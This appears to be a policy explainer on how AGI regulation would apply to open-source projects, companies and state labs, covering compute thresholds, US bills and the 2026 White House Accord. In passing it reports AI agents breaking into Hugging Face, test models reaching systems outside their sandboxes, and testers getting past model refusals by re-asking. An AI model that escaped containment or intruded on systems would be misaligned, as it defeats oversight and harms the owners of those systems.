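# Would government regulation of AGI research restrict open-source developers or only private companies?

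## The question, the three kinds of developer and what "open" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Companies, universities, volunteer projects and governments all do research that may lead to it. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed requiring licenses for some of that research and banning its most advanced results. The question is whether such restrictions would apply to volunteer projects as they would to large companies, and whether they would apply to the government's own laboratories at all.

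Government regulation could restrict open-source developers as well as private companies, depending on how the rule is worded. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, proposes that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" an artificial superintelligence. The summary does not mention open-source projects, but "person" includes volunteers. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill's criminal penalties extend to "unaffiliated individuals" as well as company decision-makers. The summary does not mention government laboratories either, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover federal ones. Other laws apply only to developers above a certain size, and most volunteer projects are smaller than that.

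The question is older than large language models. At the first AGI conference in 2008, Hibbard argued in *Open Source AI* that the law should treat the designers of advanced AI as agents of all humanity, which he thought called for an open design. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote about OpenCog, an open-source AGI project Goertzel had co-founded in 2008, and asked whether regulation would only push such work abroad or underground.

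### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ. Tech Policy Press' *Charting a New Course* describes it as a hypothetical ability to perform nearly any intellectual task a human can do. Whether AGI is still hypothetical is now disputed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

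A legislator who wanted to regulate AGI by name would need a test for it, and such a test has proved hard to write. Goertzel and Pitt describe a workshop where a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests and reached no definitive conclusion. They add that several of OpenCog's learning modules also work as narrow AI (software for one kind of task), so even the project's own developers could not cleanly separate its AGI code from its narrow AI code.

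The Sanders and Casar bill instead uses the term "artificial superintelligence", which its sponsors have described in two ways. In their summary, it means a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover AGI. In their announcement of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it means a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Under that wording, the ban would cover a system that merely equals human performance only if it met the other part of the definition, which includes any AI able to disempower humanity or overthrow the government.

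The summary also includes any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. That wording could affect developers who let the public modify their models more than those who don't.

### Training, weights and release

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines weights as the numerical parameters that govern how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. They hold what the model has learned through expensive training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

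People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. This costs far less than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical text, or a criminal might do it to remove the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, sometimes even when the new data looks harmless.

A developer releases a model by giving outsiders access to it. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's computers and customers send requests over the internet, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

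"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although company announcements and news reports often use the two interchangeably. A model's main parts are its training data, code and weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI that requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for others to study, change and share the system. Most leading models that people call open source do not meet it because, as Tse and colleagues point out, their developers withhold the datasets and the training pipeline.

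Tse and colleagues treat openness as a spectrum, and Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that no single accepted definition exists. Some developers also attach licences that restrict what users may do with a downloaded model. A statutory exemption for "open-source" models might therefore cover every downloadable model or only the few whose developers publish everything.

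Özcan and colleagues argue that regulators should care most about the weights, because an outsider can repurpose a model with the weights alone, even without the data and code needed to rebuild it from scratch.

### Who develops, and how the result is released

The debate involves three kinds of developer. A private developer is a company that builds models. The open-source community consists of volunteers, non-profits, academics and small firms that develop AI in public and share what they make. A state developer is a government body or a contractor working for one.

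A private company can release its models openly or keep them closed, because "private" describes who builds a model and "open" describes how the builder releases it. Asking whether regulation would restrict "open-source developers or only private companies" therefore treats two overlapping groups as opposites.

| Who develops | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI (open-weight) |
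| Open-source community | None, since such projects work in public | OpenCog (fully open) |
| State | An alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models | Apertus, from Switzerland's public universities and supercomputing centre (fully open) |

Two of these entries are imperfect. OpenCog is a software framework for building AGI, and its contributors publish code rather than a large set of trained weights. The entry for a closed state project rests on an allegation, because a government has little reason to announce a model it keeps to itself. Özcan and colleagues recount the claim that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use although Meta's licence forbade it. If the claim is true, a private company's open release supplied a state's closed project.

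Private companies that release open-weight models most complicate the question's distinction between open-source developers and private companies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all made by companies, among the capable open-weight models. It cites a July estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate from Mozilla that put the general gap at just over four months.

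A rule on companies that develop advanced models would apply to both GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, but not to OpenCog. A rule on publishing the weights of advanced models would apply to GLM-5.3 but not to Astra, and would also cover any volunteer group or public university that published an equally capable model. All four of Hedlin's examples are Chinese, and a US rule would bind their makers only as far as US jurisdiction reaches.

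Restricting companies would also affect volunteers indirectly. Few community projects could pay to train a frontier model (one near the limit of current ability). Many start from weights that a company has published, and they would lose that starting point if companies stopped publishing, even if no law mentioned them.

A rule can also favour openness. Hess (2026) reported in August, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that open-weight models from US companies were exempt from the federal government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. The exemption depends on how a company releases its model, so the same company would face the review for a closed model.

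Open models vary widely. In July 2025 Hugging Face, the repository where most developers publish open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models. Özcan and colleagues found that even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others. Hardly anyone proposes to regulate the small ones as AGI research, and an argument about "open models" in general can easily switch between the small ones and the large ones.

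### Research, training, release and use

A rule can apply at any of four stages, and the stage does much to decide who feels it.

The first activity a rule could restrict is research, which includes designing methods, running experiments and publishing findings. A limit on research could apply to a single academic with a laptop, or it could target one practice inside large laboratories. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build its successor, in a proposal of 30 November 2026. That delay would not affect a volunteer project without such a model.

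The government can require developers to get permission before they start training. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that, under the Sanders and Casar bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would license laboratories, authorise advanced development and keep revising the criteria for what counts as advanced. Such permits apply to developers with enough computing power to need one. Hibbard expected in 2008 that "powerful government and corporate leaders" would control the resources for advanced AI, and if he was right, a permit system would directly affect few volunteers. It could affect more of them if the department lowered its criteria or counted fine-tuning as development.

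The same rule on release would affect volunteers who work in public earlier than it would affect a company. Senate bill S. 2938, in the text on congress.wiki, defines deployment as giving access to an advanced system "outside the custody of the developer", and expressly includes releasing an open-source one. A company can train a model, study it and use it internally for months before deploying it in this sense. Contributors to a public project share each version as they make it, so once their system counted as advanced, a limit on release would in practice limit their research too.

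Rules on use apply last, to whoever runs a model or offers it to the public. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, are one example. Özcan and colleagues note that they cover services built on both open and closed models and deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A hobbyist who publishes weights but runs no service faces less risk from such a rule than a company that builds a chatbot on those weights.

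One law can cover several stages. Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing a superintelligence. The ban on acquiring is unusual because, read literally, it would cover someone who only downloads the weights, which a rule aimed at developers would not do.

### Two scenarios and the ground between them

In the leave-alone scenario, governments place no binding rules specific to advanced AI research. General law still applies, so a developer who breaks into a computer network or infringes a copyright is still liable. In the heavy-regulation scenario, governments license, cap, delay or ban advanced AI research or the release of its results. At the end of 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all fall between these two extremes.

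The United States is closer to the first. Tam's *United States*, a law-firm survey of frontier AI rules, describes a federal government that relies mostly on voluntary safeguards while several states impose their own duties. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires a licence to do research.

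Amodei's proposal goes further. It would require companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and would let the government block a model that independent testers found unsafe. He rejects a pause or a ban as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The Sanders and Casar bill is the strictest of these proposals. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced development until the new department has written its rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. When the two introduced it, the Los Angeles Times gave it little chance of passing in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), because Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

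The first of those obstacles is gone. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders means to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Trump can still veto it. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge that the new majority's AI policy is still unclear, and they expect that states may move faster than Congress.

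## If governments leave AGI research alone

If governments leave AGI research alone, no special law would stop open-source developers from trying to build AGI. But they would still need training data, chips, money and skilled people. Large companies have far more of each, and hardly any open-source developers could afford to do frontier research.

### What limits developers when no special law applies

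Copyright law applies to every developer who trains on other people's work. Most training text comes from the public internet, and much of it is under copyright. Grogan (2026) notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that OpenAI told the UK government it would be "impossible" to train modern AI without such material. Courts in several countries have not yet settled whether such training is legal. A company can buy licences or settle a lawsuit, but a volunteer project usually can't. If the project publishes its training data, copyright owners can also easily check whether their work is in it.

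Developers also depend on their suppliers' terms. Companies that sell access to closed models commonly forbid customers from training rival models on the outputs, and they can cut off anyone who does. Governments face suppliers' terms too. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan takes this as a sign that the government won't let companies' usage policies decide how it uses AI for national security. He argues that open-weight models suit governments better because no supplier can withdraw a model that the government already holds.

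The most advanced AI chips are scarcer for Chinese developers because the United States restricts their sale to China. These controls regulate trade rather than research, so they could stay in force even if governments left research alone. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then. In November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

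Skilled researchers are expensive too, and a volunteer project has to attract them without paying a salary. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. Their counterparts at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese open-weight developer, earn $100,000 to $200,000, or about half as much after adjusting for the cost of living.

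### The cost of a frontier training run

Frontier training now costs more than even large community projects can afford. In July 2022 a consortium called BigScience released BLOOM, a fully open language model that more than 1,000 researchers had worked on. A 2024 essay from the think tank Chatham House describes BLOOM as comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced two years earlier. Eight months after BLOOM, OpenAI released GPT-4, which took about 57 times as much computation to train.

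Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, which labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | Open | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 57 |
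| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,350 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 13 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 178 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 26 |

Grogan collects estimates of training costs, which run from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to $60–100 million for GPT-4 and roughly $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. These figures cover only the training of the finished model. Epoch AI points out that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, including tests of whether a new method works at a larger scale. A volunteer group that managed to pay for one large training run would still lack the experiments needed to design it well.

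Grogan himself draws a different conclusion from the costs, arguing that open models have already reached the frontier and that expensive training no longer protects the companies that pay for it. His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that, by his account, matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Efficient training clearly does help. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch's general index of ability and took roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation, although it came six months later. But Epoch considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated, and R1 came from a company with a hedge fund behind it. Even if Grogan is right about the cost, most volunteer projects can't afford $6 million.

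### Copying and distillation

A developer with less computing power can try to catch up by copying. Researchers change jobs, talk to each other and reconstruct methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several other laboratories built reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1.

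Large companies can copy from open developers too, though. They read the academic literature and can use anything an open project publishes, so Epoch AI doubts that such a project could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Many open developers face a gap of roughly that size. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese open-weight developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined.

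Distillation helps smaller developers more. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Google made a similar complaint about someone who sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Distilling a model doesn't take enormous amounts of text. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The results get worse as the receiving model gets smaller, so one that a hobbyist can run at home keeps much less of the original's ability. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights)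 scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computation a developer needs several times over, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Reasoning ability also seems to require large-scale trial-and-error training, which a developer has to pay for separately. And distillation only works if the developer has access to the stronger model. Without regulation, a company may keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, and no law would require it to offer wider access.

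### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May, then averaged the results. Each day's lag was the time since the latest date on which the leading model wasn't clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. For example, if the best open-weight model on 1 May matched the leading model of 1 January, the lag on 1 May would be four months.

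The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the open model as caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

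The true gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their strongest models, and Epoch can't score a model that outsiders haven't tested.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as finding a vulnerability or breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. V4-Pro matched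 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran both models on simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier, so "4 to 7 months" understates how far V4-Pro trails on long attacks.

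The simulations had no active defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The results don't apply to other abilities or predict how soon an open model will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

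Later tests suggest that those jumps did create some gap between open-weight and closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind.

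Whether the gap is closing depends on how and when it is measured. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that it is shrinking drastically. Epoch's general index suggests that it has widened slightly from an earlier estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, argues that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory makes an advance and narrowing as others work out how it was done.

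Companies made all the leading open-weight models in these tests, so none of these figures measures how far volunteers trail companies. A community project that trains a model from scratch is much more than four months behind, while one that fine-tunes GLM-5.3 starts at the level Z.ai has already reached.

### Companies decide what to publish

Companies have repeatedly changed their minds about publishing weights without any legal order, and volunteers who build on those weights have had no say.

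OpenAI at first advocated openness. It initially held back GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and in 2023 it wrote that it had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness". In August 2025 it published the weights of two gpt-oss models, and two days later released GPT-5 as a closed model. The larger gpt-oss model scores 141 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150, so OpenAI gave outsiders a useful model without releasing the weights of its best one.

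Meta shifted from releasing its models' weights to withholding them, then partly back. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* that openness improves privacy and safety and lets outsiders improve Meta's models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, including Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it withheld the weights of their successor, Muse Spark, although it reportedly planned to offer open versions of its new models "eventually". In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

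Chinese companies have also moved in both directions between open and closed releases. Baidu had committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason. Epoch saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases in early 2026, when the company offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, but Hedlin counts the later Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models. Epoch attributes such changes to business incentives, government strategy and chief executives' beliefs.

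Many researchers would notice if Alibaba stopped releasing open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) reports a software search of 21 million scientific articles for work that used language models. Among articles from the first half of 2026 that used only one family of models, 44% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Alibaba's Qwen. Without new releases, researchers' existing copies would fall further behind closed models each month.

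### The White House Accord

Companies can also promise to follow safety rules that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

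The two-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

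The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. None of the four layers limits how large a model a company may train or whether it may publish the weights.

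A voluntary commitment applies only to those who make it. The accord refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but its signatories promise only that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). No community project signed, and few could comply even if they wanted to, because an informal group of volunteers has no board of directors and no money for an outside auditor.

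The makers of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Qwen3.8 didn't sign the accord either, so it covers the leading American closed models but not the strongest open-weight ones. The government's voluntary testing framework of August is limited in much the same way. Google, Meta and OpenAI also publish open-weight models, but their promise covers those models only if they count as frontier models. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law eventually. A law could apply to developers who never agreed to it, and Congress would have to decide whether to include volunteers.

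### The case for leaving research alone

Chatham House's essay argues that open development increases competition. Small companies can fine-tune published weights instead of paying one of a few large suppliers. The essay warns that licensing AI developers could leave development to the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. In AISI's tests, one long run on simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which gives an idea of how much competition can lower prices.

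A critic can reply that the market became concentrated while governments largely left it alone. The gap in computing power would remain without regulation, and every open-weight competitor depends on some company's willingness to publish its weights. Chatham House itself recommends rules in proportion to a developer's size and public investment in open AI, so its argument works better against licences for small developers than against all regulation.

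Open weights also let outside researchers test a model independently, keep a copy so that others can repeat an experiment, and look for bias or security flaws. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. But outsiders can only examine what a company publishes. Published weights reveal little about the training data, and the most capable models are closed. Without a law that requires access, the public learns about those models mostly from the companies and the auditors they choose.

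Chatham House thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies will control a powerful technology, and it wants governments to treat spreading that power as a goal in its own right. But published weights also give power to criminals. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its cyber tests on the open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

### The case against

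The main argument for regulation is that developers don't bear most of the harm their models can do. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for about $1,000 each. If criminals did this, Firefox users would suffer the damage, while Z.ai, the model's developer, would lose little. Under general law, victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges, but usually only after the harm is done. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer is also hard to trace.

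Supporters of open models answer that the same weights help people protect themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. AISI's lag partly supports both views, since defenders with access to the best closed models get several months to prepare, but many hospitals will need longer.

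The Hugging Face break-in also weakens the case for regulating open developers first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems outside their test environments. These incidents support supervising large laboratories more than restricting volunteers.

Racing is a separate problem. A company that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to slow down. A law could hold every company to the same delay. The accord is meant to get a similar result by agreement, but signatories face no legal penalty for breaking it, and the Chinese companies never joined.

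Opponents of regulation can reply that a law in one country wouldn't hold back companies in another, and that rivalry has benefits. For example, DeepSeek's success persuaded Baidu to publish its weights. Laboratories also may not all have the same goal, since Epoch suggests that some Chinese developers may be competing on price rather than trying to build the most capable model.

However, rivalry may not keep open developers close to the frontier. The leading companies can use their best models to speed up their own research, and can run more copies of them than anyone else. Epoch calls the speedup "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" so far and expects it to grow within a few years. If it does, open developers could fall further behind even with the same share of the world's chips.

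## How size and revenue thresholds decide who is covered

Most laws on frontier AI don't mention open source. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law, and a federal bill is pending in the House of Representatives. All four base a developer's duties on how much computation it used to train a model and how much money it earns or spends. A company that gives its models away can have the same duties as one that sells access to them, while most volunteer projects are too small to have any.

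### Estimating training computation

Outsiders rarely see a company's training records, but they can estimate the computation from two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses for any one token) and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so N can be much smaller than the total number of parameters.

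The 6 is approximate. To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which makes 2 operations. During training, software also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more.

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, reportedly has 49 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter, each training token would take about 294 billion operations. A model of this size would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, after about 34 trillion tokens, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American measures, after about 340 trillion. These calculations don't show how many tokens Mistral actually used, and that number may be unpublished. It can't be determined from the published weights, although the parameter count can.

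The formula covers one training run, so it leaves out failed runs and experiments. It also underestimates reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), where the model has to generate many practice answers to learn from.

Of the models in the previous section's table, only Grok 4 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimates. The largest open one, DeepSeek V4-Pro, took about a tenth of that. Newer open models may have taken more, but the open models in the table are too small for the American rules to cover, and would be even if their developers had kept the weights private.

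### The four American measures

California's SB 53 set the pattern. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold. Those that also earn more than $500 million a year are "large frontier developers" and have further duties.

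New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, as Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses California's revenue test instead. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

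Illinois' SB 315 generally follows the other two states' laws, but only Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), so members of the public can't sue a developer under it.

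Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), in July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers instead of two.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Threshold for heavier duties | Duties of every frontier developer | Added duties of larger developers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million a year | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | Publish a safety framework; send risk assessments to the state | 1 January 2026 |
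| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million a year | Transparency report; incident reports | Safety framework; disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million a year | Transparency report; incident reports | Safety framework; annual independent audit; anonymous channel for whistleblowers | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
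| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Transparency report; incident reports, normally within 72 hours | Large: safety framework, annual audit, registration. Very large: also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Not law; framework due a year after enactment at the earliest |

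A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

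Other legislators have copied the state thresholds. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah Republican proposed a bill with the same 10²⁶ and $500 million figures, and that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Obernolte and Trahan also used $500 million in their June discussion draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They changed to a combination of revenue and spending before introducing the bill in July.

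### The November redraft

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption" and reported on 29 November that she hadn't released the full text. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Neither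 report mentions new thresholds or an exemption for open models.

The change matters most to a company that is large under state law but not under the federal bill. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI over three years. The bill as introduced would free it from the states' safety-framework duty, and wouldn't impose a federal one because the company hasn't spent $1 billion. If the bill only set a floor, the stronger state duty would still apply.

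### What an open release changes

None of the four measures exempts open-weight or open-source models. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights fits that definition at least as well as selling access does, so a company that crosses the thresholds has to publish a transparency report for an open model as it would for a closed one.

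Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a company that deploys a closed model and later publishes its weights may need to write a second report. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's duty to guard them from theft, which applies until the day of release. A federal safety framework would have to describe how the developer protects "nonpublic" weights, and Skadden notes that Illinois requires the same for "unreleased" ones.

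Under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, including open ones, aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A site such as Hugging Face can therefore host a frontier model without taking on the duties of the company that trained it. It is less clear whether someone who fine-tunes the model is also exempt.

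### A large company, a small company and a non-profit

Suppose a company earns $800 million a year, has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years, and publishes a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It is a large frontier developer under all four measures and has the same main duties as a closed competitor of the same size. If the model had taken only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the company had no larger model, it would have no duties under any of the four.

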